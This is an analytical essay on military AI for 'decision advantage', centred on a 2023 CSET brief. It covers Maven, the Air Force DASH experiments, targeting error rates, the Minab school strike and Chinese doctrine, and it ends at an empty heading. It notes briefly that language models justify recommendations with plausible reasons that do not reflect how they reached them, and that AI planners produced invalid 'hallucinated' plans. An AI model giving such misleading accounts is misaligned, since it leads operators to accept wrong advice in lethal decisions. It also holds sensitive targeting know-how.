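# Decision advantage as the goal of military AI: the 2023 account by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim

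## What decision advantage means in the 2023 brief

Decision advantage, a term from military strategy and intelligence, means the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent. Armed forces now often give it as their reason for wanting artificial intelligence (AI). *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a March 2023 policy brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, examines the dangers of using AI to pursue it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the brief. Hoffman was a research fellow and Kim a semester research analyst on the centre's CyberAI Project. According to their CSET profiles, Hoffman had earlier worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on cyber strategy and the overlap between nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, and Kim studied foreign service at Georgetown.

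The brief is about AI failures that affect important decisions. Hoffman and Kim expect machine learning to influence how political and military leaders perceive their situation, weigh their options and judge their adversaries. These systems always have some chance of failing, and the known fixes for one problem tend to worsen performance elsewhere. So leaders who turn to AI to reduce uncertainty also become uncertain about whether it will fail and what will happen if it does. Hoffman and Kim call this a "core dilemma" and argue that failures could cause a conflict to escalate in intensity or scope. They still want militaries to use AI, but on narrow questions that suit it and with senior decision-makers involved in the testing. In some areas, they think militaries should perhaps not use it at all.

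### Machine learning, the decision cycle and command

Machine learning means building software that makes predictions from patterns in data. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) give the example of a model that classifies an image as "jeep", "truck", "tank" or none of these. Engineers collect data, use it to estimate the model (training), run new images through it (inference) and connect it to a working system (deployment). The model typically outputs a score, and the system acts once the score crosses a threshold. The system will flag some trucks as tanks if the threshold is low and miss some tanks if it is high. Unless the model separates trucks from tanks perfectly, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

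The decision cycle is the repeated sequence of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing and acting. Military writers usually call it the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), after the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Price (2024), in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, cites a 1987 briefing in which Boyd equated the loop with command and control, the process by which commanders direct and coordinate their forces. Boyd put the most weight on orientation. Two staffs can interpret the same map differently because of their training, culture and experience, and getting the map sooner does not remove that difference. Boyd complained that after the evacuation of Saigon in 1975 and the failed Desert One operation in 1980, the institutional response was to ask for more sensors, computers and satellites. Price thinks Boyd overdid the complaint, and points to radar aircraft such as AWACS,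 which few Americans would now willingly go to war without.

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list six functions of AI-enabled systems: they ingest data into a knowledge base, generate insights for individual users, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share a common picture and connect to existing systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that such software also recommends targets and gives commanders ranked courses of action, and they call the presumption that human judgment remains intact flawed. A commander who takes the top-ranked option may be making the decision only formally, because the software has already done much of the work of interpreting the situation.

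### Better and faster than whom?

The brief's executive summary uses the phrase "decision advantage" without formally defining it, but its first sentence gives two components: "better, faster decision-making". Speed is easier to define, as the time between an observation and the order that responds to it. Quality is harder to define because luck can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. For the term to be useful, "better" has to mean roughly that the choice serves the decider's aims in the actual situation, and does so more reliably than luck would.

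Decision advantage is also relative to an opponent. If one side cuts its planning time from twelve hours to six while the other goes from twelve to three, the first side has doubled its speed but fallen behind. If both sides adopt the same software with equal success, neither gains an advantage, and both are now exposed to the software's failures.

Official definitions differ in emphasis from the brief's. Under the US Air Force's definition of November 2021, decision advantage comes from understanding the situation and being able to exchange information and make and communicate decisions, through "advantages in all domains". The definition doesn't mention speed and only implies an opponent. Price doubts that anyone can hold an advantage in every domain, and objects more fundamentally that the definition stops at the decision, when only the action that follows can gain anything. Price would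 therefore add initiative, meaning timely action that leaves the opponent fewer options and forces it to restart its own decision loop. The Army's phrase "decision dominance" is closer to the brief. A general explained it in 2021 as the ability to sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary.

Intelligence scholars also define decision advantage. Jennifer Sims, in a 2022 book quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-3* (2025), defines it as having more options than the opponent and choosing among them with greater certainty, timeliness and impact. "Timeliness" is a better word than "speed", for reasons given below.

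Decision advantage is easily confused with information advantage and analytic superiority. Information advantage, in Price's usage, is having the right information at the right time and recognising that it is right. It contributes to decision advantage, but a headquarters can have it and still fail to act on what it knows. Analytic superiority, the term Grossman and Goldman promote, is further removed from command decisions. It is the advantage a force gets from collecting data, building models and deploying them in military systems, while degrading the adversary's ability to do the same. On their account, a "good enough" model in service is better than a more capable one still in the laboratory. The term covers a drone that locks onto a patch of pixels and steers itself into a tank without a commander making any decisions during the final approach. A force could therefore have analytic superiority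 in its weapons without having decision advantage in its headquarters.

The Pentagon has also weakened the term by stretching it. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", and an official news report from Joint Base San Antonio refers to its five "decision advantage outcomes". The law firm Akin lists them in *Department of Defense (DoD) Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), and the last is efficient enterprise business operations. Better payroll software, for example, would be useful, but there is no opponent to gain an advantage over.

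The most recent extension concerns time. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (August 2026), Murray, Annett and Giordano write about contests over what people believe and how they decide. They argue that speed is only one element of the advantage, alongside accurate information, its analysis, fidelity to context and what they call temporal synchronization. Beliefs and alliances keep shifting between the time a staff observes a situation and the time it acts, so the staff may reason perfectly from information that is out of date. In *Part 2* they propose that machines should sample the environment continuously, under human direction, while a person still makes the decision.

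Murray and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they offer no way to measure how well synchronized a staff is. Cognitive warfare is also a disputed idea. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, the officer who led the team behind the Army's Decision Advantage concept for 2040 worries that cognitive warfare rests on the same flawed foundation as earlier military efforts at influence. But the point about stale observations doesn't depend on cognitive warfare, because it applies to observations of tanks as well as of opinions.

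### What leaders want to know

Hoffman and Kim say decision-makers most want AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield, the adversary's intentions and capabilities, and their own capacity to withstand an attack.

The location of an enemy's armour is a matter of fact. Camouflage and decoys make it harder to find, but more and better data will usually bring a staff closer to the answer. An enemy's capabilities, such as the range of a missile, are also matters of fact, but in practice they can be harder to determine. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that adversaries work hard to hide their rarest and most valuable capabilities, and a model that needs many examples may have only a handful.

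Data may be unable to reveal an enemy leader's intentions, because the leader may not have decided yet. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to tossing a fair coin. Enough tosses will make an observer very sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, but no number of tosses will show how the next one will land. They quote an official Russian statement about the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty", and reply that nobody can do this in most real settings. An opponent is even harder to predict than a coin, because an opponent who learns of a prediction can do something else.

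People can misinterpret even a correct forecast. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of Croesus, who asked an oracle about attacking Persia and heard that he would destroy a great empire. The prophecy was accurate, but the empire he destroyed was his own.

Leaders can have difficulty judging their own capacity to withstand an attack, even though a government can inspect its own forces. Probasco and colleagues report that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own side, because units with poor communications may not transmit their position or status accurately, while another platform floods the data stream with readings from one sensor. Leaders must also judge how their forces would fare in an attack that hasn't happened. Engineers can calculate whether a bunker will survive a given blast, but whether a command network will hold up under an attack designed to surprise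 it depends on choices the enemy has yet to make, so some of the uncertainty about the enemy's intentions applies here too. Models of whole campaigns exist, but few military models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated.

The brief's recommendations fit this division fairly well. Hoffman and Kim would apply AI to narrow questions and leave problems such as "interpreting an adversary's intent" to human judgment. The case for human judgment is modest, since a general can predict chance events no better than a computer can, but an analyst can draw on context that no dataset holds. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) argues in economic terms that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgment more valuable and therefore a more tempting target for an enemy.

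### Three awkward cases

A side that decides quickly on false information has only speed, so it has no decision advantage. The Air Force requires understanding, which leads to the same conclusion. Price's emphasis on initiative makes the case a little less clear, because even a mistaken attack forces the enemy to respond. The case is troubling because, until the falsehood comes to light, the staff has every reason to believe that it has decision advantage.

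Read strictly, the definition denies decision advantage to a side that decides correctly but more slowly than its opponent. That seems too harsh if the decision still arrives in time to matter. A commander with a week to respond gains little by answering in an hour, so Sims's "timeliness" is a better criterion here than speed. Murray and colleagues describe the risks of deciding too quickly or too slowly. A quick decision based on a single snapshot may no longer fit the situation, and a slow one may come after the moment for acting has passed. The phrase "better, faster" gives no way to weigh quality against speed, and much of the difficulty in using AI for command lies in finding one.

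In the last case, a side's own decisions do not improve at all, and it gains only by damaging its opponent's. This counts as an advantage on a relative definition, and Boyd would have agreed. Price stresses that Boyd aimed less to get through the loop faster than to trap the adversary in confusion and mistrust. Price also reads the Army's 2018 concept for multi-domain operations as seeking advantage chiefly by attacking enemy cognition. Counting this case is right, and I think most strategists would agree, but it means that one side can hold the "advantage" even when both are deciding badly. A confused adversary is also harder to read, so the side that caused the confusion may know less about the other's intentions than before.

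### Whether better decisions "will be decisive"

According to the opening sentence of the executive summary, strategists in the two countries see AI's potential for better, faster decision-making, "which will be decisive in future military conflicts". The last clause may be part of the strategists' view, but a clause that follows a comma in this way ordinarily gives the writer's own. "See the potential" also suggests more agreement from the writer than "believe in the potential" would, because "see" implies that the potential exists.

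Elsewhere in the executive summary, Hoffman and Kim write of "reaping the benefits of AI for decision advantage", so they think there are benefits. They don't argue there that these benefits will decide wars. CSET's one-page *Summary* of the brief opens with the statement that militaries "seek to harness" AI for decision advantage, and omits the word "decisive". Hoffman and Kim seem to accept the strategists' premise as a starting point and focus on what it leaves out.

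As stated, the premise is too strong a claim about war. Forces must act on a decision before it can help win a war, and they need ammunition and fuel to do so. Price adds that even perfectly executed operations may fail if they serve a flawed strategy, and gives Afghanistan as an arguable example.

The brief's warning holds whether or not faster and better decisions settle wars, because it depends only on leaders believing that they do and buying AI accordingly. The advice, however, depends on whether that belief is true. If it is, a country that holds back from AI takes a grave risk, and the sensible question is how to use AI safely. If such decisions matter only somewhat, leaders are risking an AI failure in a crisis for a smaller benefit, and keeping AI out of some decisions altogether looks much more attractive.

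## How AI is meant to make military decisions faster and better

Armed forces use AI in the decision cycle for sensing (finding things), command and control (planning and directing their own forces), and targeting (choosing what to strike and with which weapon). The Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI platform, helps with all three. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

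### Sensing

Sensing uses drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images for objects of interest, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each possible target. An analyst then checks the label.

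This shortens the "observe" stage, where armed forces collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that only gathered the data, without recognising anything in it, would still save a great deal of time.

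A detection model may produce more false alarms and more misses when conditions change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on winter or European scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. A model trained on sharp images may also do badly if combat yields only blurry ones. Confidence scores do not reliably warn of such errors, because classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. Even a correct label may leave out what matters most, since an overhead image can show that something is a building without showing who is inside.

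### Command and control

Here the software takes in the positions and readiness of friendly units, stocks of fuel and weapons, the weather and the commander's guidance, and produces schedules or "courses of action" (candidate plans). Staff officers choose among them and amend them, and a commander approves the result. This saves time mostly between "orient" and "decide", when a staff works out what it could do.

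American air planning shows why commanders want faster decisions. The standard planning cycle takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Planners match targets to weapons and weapons to aircraft, then add crews, escorts, refuelling tankers and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day starts, and a late change to one mission can disrupt many others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that one of them saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They estimate that scheduling software like that used by parcel companies could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review.

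That is a projection, since nobody has built the system, and parcel companies don't have to plan for attacks on their vehicles. Their other case study, on ammunition, is also a projection. They expect AI to speed up resupply as well as artillery targeting, which Maven has already sped up so much that guns could run out of shells sooner.

The US Air Force has measured some effects directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in mid-2025, six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools that pick the best weapon for an identified target. The organisers compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools made recommendations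 in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than a commander could read.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a less favorable account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. In one type of error, it chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Ten plans against three is also far less than the 30-fold difference in the other account, so the two may be using different measures. Both accounts of DASH 2 describe a very large gain in speed, but neither reports a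 gain in quality.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the task was to produce whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

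The comparison somewhat favours the AI tools, because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The participants, mostly trained in air operations, had an hour for problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the humans often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and the written guidance beforehand so that its software could process them.

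Stress and unfamiliar problems are normal in war, so that part of the test seems fair, but tidy data is less common. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which staff added by hand, and weather caused the infrared mistake in DASH 2. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme, so saving 18 minutes there matters little if the other steps take hours. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

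In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first suggested what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Henley attributes this to the tool in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, but the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions and that analysis was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Neither account gives an error rate, and errors matter more when each tool relies on the one before it. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 73 percent of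 the time, unless someone caught the mistakes.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of the latest sprint, again credits AI with faster decisions but gives no figures comparing people with machines. In it, Ohlund says future experiments will include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These will be more realistic but harder to score. The DASH 2 and DASH 3 figures measure whether a plan was valid, but a valid plan may still lose to an opponent who replans just as quickly.

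### Targeting

For targeting, Maven combines sensor detections with the locations and capabilities of friendly forces and information about civilians in the area. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Most of the time saved is therefore between "decide" and "act".

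The ranking helps identify which weapon can reach a target soonest, but not whether the target is lawful or worth hitting, so a good ranking can make a bad target easier to strike. Outdated records can also cause errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how headquarters keep separate copies of target lists in spreadsheets and slides. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy, the second may bomb it. A shared database would improve decisions by preventing that mistake, but if nobody had corrected the original entry, everyone would receive the same wrong information.

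The best-known result comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, went poorly. But Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that in later exercises about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. This is evidence about speed and staffing, though it compares an exercise with a war, and the headline figure does not measure what share of the targets were wrong.

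The corps had an even higher goal, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds. Officials have credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS writes that Maven can bring such gains without reducing the quality of judgment, but gives no error rates to support this.

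### Where decision support works and where it fails

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to examine a system's scope, its data and the way people work with it. Scope means the range of uses the system was designed and tested for. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood and the data apply directly. Weather forecasts also rest on physics and vast records, but they are reliable only about a week ahead. Forecasts of a popular uprising have neither physics nor comparable data to rest on.

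Chatbots are especially hard to keep within scope because they seem able to do everything. A system's reliability also depends partly on who is using it. A tool that summarises reports may be useful to a trained intelligence officer but could mislead a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors.

Probasco and colleagues illustrate the limits of training data with a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it learned from pictures of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Engineers can fill some gaps with simulated data. This works for missiles and ships, whose behaviour they can model and test, but much less well for political decisions. By these standards, matching weapons to targets in DASH was a favourable case because the task was narrow and the relevant facts were mostly physical.

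How people and machines interact is harder to test. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that an automated system is right, even when one's own senses suggest otherwise. An analyst may accept a wrong label or overlook a vehicle because the software drew no box around it. Probasco and colleagues note that researchers have documented this bias among users of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. Language models may make it worse by justifying a recommendation with plausible reasons that do not reflect how they reached it. In experiments, such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

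Organisations can add to the problem. Leaders who see how much time the software saves may cut the staff or the time allowed for a decision, leaving fewer people or less time for checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that officers may stop cross-checking because they believe the system has already done it. The US Navy is more cautious with an older system, the Close-In Weapon System, which is a last-ditch defence for ships. It can fire automatically, but crews may switch on that mode only under strict conditions.

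Operators can also trust AI too little. The War Zone recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced it was dangerous. Trust should depend on how reliable the tools are. In DASH 3, a participant who began as a sceptic came to trust the tools, while describing some of their output as "about 80% solutions". The official article presents this growing trust as progress, but a more useful measure would be how many of the tools' errors the operators caught at the beginning and at the end.

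The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, even though a person's approval may be only a formality.

### Ten times as many targets

Speed and accuracy have to improve together. Suppose a hypothetical staff checks 100 possible targets a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If AI lets it check 1,000 a day with the same error rate, its mistakes rise from 2 a day to 20.

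| | Targets checked per day | Share wrong | Wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Staff with AI, same accuracy | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Staff with AI, same daily errors | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

To keep the total at two mistakes a day, the error rate has to fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A second round of human review could achieve this by catching 18 of the 20 mistakes. But if the staff has 200 working hours a day, it now has only 12 minutes per target instead of two hours, and automation bias makes the reviewers less likely to object.

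Speed alone does not make each strike more dangerous, since a slower staff with the same error rate could also make 20 mistakes if it worked through the same 1,000 targets over ten days. But the slower staff can discover what went wrong on the first day and correct it before the second. A faster staff may also find more targets, including doubtful ones that it would otherwise never have reached.

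### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came very close to the definition of decision advantage when he said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

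The figures are better evidence for "faster" than for "smarter", and even on speed they need careful reading. Planners often prepare targets long before a war, so the number struck on the first day does not show how quickly anyone chose them. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

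The Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the sites hit on the first day. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

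Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline overstates that finding, since AI is only one of the three causes. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

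These explanations may all be partly true. Maven could have worked as designed and still passed on an old record, and a staff using paper files could have made the same mistake. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may still have relied too heavily on the software, because automation bias arises when a person has the final say. Settling the matter would require evidence of what the reviewers saw, how long they had and whether they could have learned that the building was a school.

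People also make such mistakes without modern AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. A low error rate doesn't rule out a disaster either. If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1 percent, half the demanding rate in the example above.

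Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't check cannot know whether its tools are helping. As of 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

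## Why the United States and China both seek decision advantage

The experiments and the war in Iran give good evidence that AI speeds up military decisions, but much weaker evidence that it improves them. The United States and China still want to use AI for these decisions. Hoffman and Kim's 2023 CSET brief opens by explaining that strategists in both countries expect better, faster decisions to be decisive. Documents from the two countries largely support this, though American officials write more about speed and Chinese officers more about information. The two armed forces also hope AI will fix different faults in their command systems.

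### Linking the American services

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the American services. Suppose an Air Force drone finds a missile launcher, and the nearest weapon that can hit it belongs to the Army. If the services run separate networks, the report may pass through several headquarters, and the launcher may be gone before the Army hears of it. Under JADC2, the drone's data would go directly into a shared system, software would compare the weapons available in every service, and a commander would choose one. AI is meant to sort the data from the sensors.

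The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, supports the aim but calls JADC2 only the latest of many Pentagon attempts to achieve it. In its policy brief, CSBA lists common complaints, including ambiguous concepts, disjointed programmes and an overemphasis on technology, and says fully integrated command is probably as unattainable as it was 60 years ago. The doctrine is disjointed too. B. A. Friedman, an Air Force strategic analyst, points out in *Finding the Right Model* (2023) that Air Force doctrine makes decision advantage the explicit goal of information warfare, while the joint concept on the same subject does not define the term.

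The expectation that AI will matter in great-power competition predates the brief. Bob Work signed the memo that launched Project Maven while he was deputy secretary of defense. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* recounts that in November 2017, a few months after leaving office, he called AI and autonomy the "pacing technological competition between great powers". The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which advised the US government, later wrote that AI-enabled weapon systems could help commanders make "faster, better, and more relevant decisions". But tools for decision advantage made up only a small fraction of the Pentagon's 685 AI projects in 2021, according to an article from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC).

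### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It does not contain the terms "JADC2" or "decision advantage", although "decision advantage" was in the subtitle of the 2023 strategy. The aim continues in a project called Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

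Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", but he mostly means how fast the department adopts software. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy, and a board that meets monthly to waive internal rules. A headquarters could get a new model every month and still take three days to plan an air attack. Hegseth does connect the speed of adoption to the speed of decision-making, since he wants the department to release updates faster than an enemy can adapt to them, in effect a decision cycle for the whole institution.

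Hegseth asks for less evidence of quality. The department's AI office must track how much people use each system and its "mission impact", which might include better decisions, but he sets no separate measure of whether decisions improve. He also tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

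Elise Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, makes the closest American match to the brief's opening sentence. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), she predicts that differences in decision-making capability and speed "will prove to be decisive". She speaks for herself, not for the government, and unlike Hegseth she asks for measures of decision quality.

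### Intelligentized warfare

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects the weapons and extracts data from them. Intelligentization adds AI, because by then there is more data than people can manage. In 2020, Xi Jinping presented the three together as the route to a "world-class" military by mid-century.

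Some of the Chinese writing is about speed. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes that intelligent combat systems will shorten the OODA loop and make "instant kills" possible. Two officers from an air defence brigade, Gao and Chen, describe an "order-dispatch" method of targeting. Planners now assign weapons to targets in advance. Under the order-dispatch method, headquarters would publish a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to the weapon best able to strike it, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, therefore places decision support at the centre of intelligentized warfare, ahead of autonomous weapons.

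China borrowed the loop from the United States. PLA texts cite Boyd, and Friedman argues that the PLA has organised its high-level staffs around Boyd's idea. The PLA's doctrine of "systems confrontation" divides a force into five parts, for reconnaissance and intelligence, information confrontation, command, firepower and support. Friedman matches the first four to observe, orient, decide and act. The citations are better evidence of borrowing than this resemblance, because any army needs scouts, a headquarters and guns, and the information confrontation system, which covers electronic and cyber warfare, does not fit "orient" well.

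Friedman also treats the PLA's "information domination" as equivalent to decision advantage. The two are not the same, but the comparison reflects what Chinese strategists emphasise. According to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, they believe that whichever force best gathers and exploits information will gain a decisive advantage. In the related doctrine of "systems destruction", the PLA would attack an enemy's communications, sensors and command posts to paralyse its forces without destroying most of them. One of the listed aims is to slow the enemy down.

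### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records show whether the PLA's spending matches its doctrine. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. One of them wrote in Breaking Defense that the team had reviewed 21,000 equipment contracts, so AI accounted for about 1.6 percent of those. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* quotes their conclusion that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for developing AI.

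For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The total can't be compared directly with the 2020 figure, because the researchers counted requests instead of contracts, covered two years and included such things as data labelling and smart manufacturing. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to find ships and submarines, an area where the PLA hopes to offset American strengths. Several were for software that would read news and social media and forecast unrest or political tension, a task to which AI is poorly suited.

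Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The PLA probably published the requests to reach commercial firms, since state defence conglomerates have struggled with AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) had already examined how the PLA draws on civilian AI. Nobody outside China can tell from a request whether a supplier delivered a working product.

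Wang and colleagues found the same gap between plans and results. They reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found many reports of units using AI to run warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the OODA loop. There have since been changes, or at least demonstrations. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed researchers testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. The PLA also reorganised in April 2024, creating an Information Support Force to run its networks. These steps show serious intent, but China, unlike the United States, has not used AI decision support in a large war.

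### Chinese warnings about faster war

Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reports that many Chinese experts think AI will make it harder for Beijing to control military crises and benefit from them. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found widespread concern about rapid, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic conflict. These concerns are more pressing because, in Bresnick's account, China has taken growing military risks under Xi while losing interest in managing crises responsibly.

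Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little about escalation in the PLA literature. Both findings can be right. Many of the journals in the RAND study are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer writing about target tracking has no particular reason to discuss how wars spread. The PLA may also keep such discussion in classified journals or leave it to civilians. PLA-affiliated researchers who do raise the danger sometimes attribute it to other countries. Three of them warned in 2024 that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons could more easily intervene in other regions.

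PLA writers discuss errors more openly. Some expect AI to change the "fog of war" without removing it, because an enemy can feed the software fake signals and maps. Others worry about "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the system selects. These doubts qualify Hoffman and Kim's claim, because Chinese strategists may expect the side with better information to win and still doubt that AI will supply it.

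### Different faults to repair

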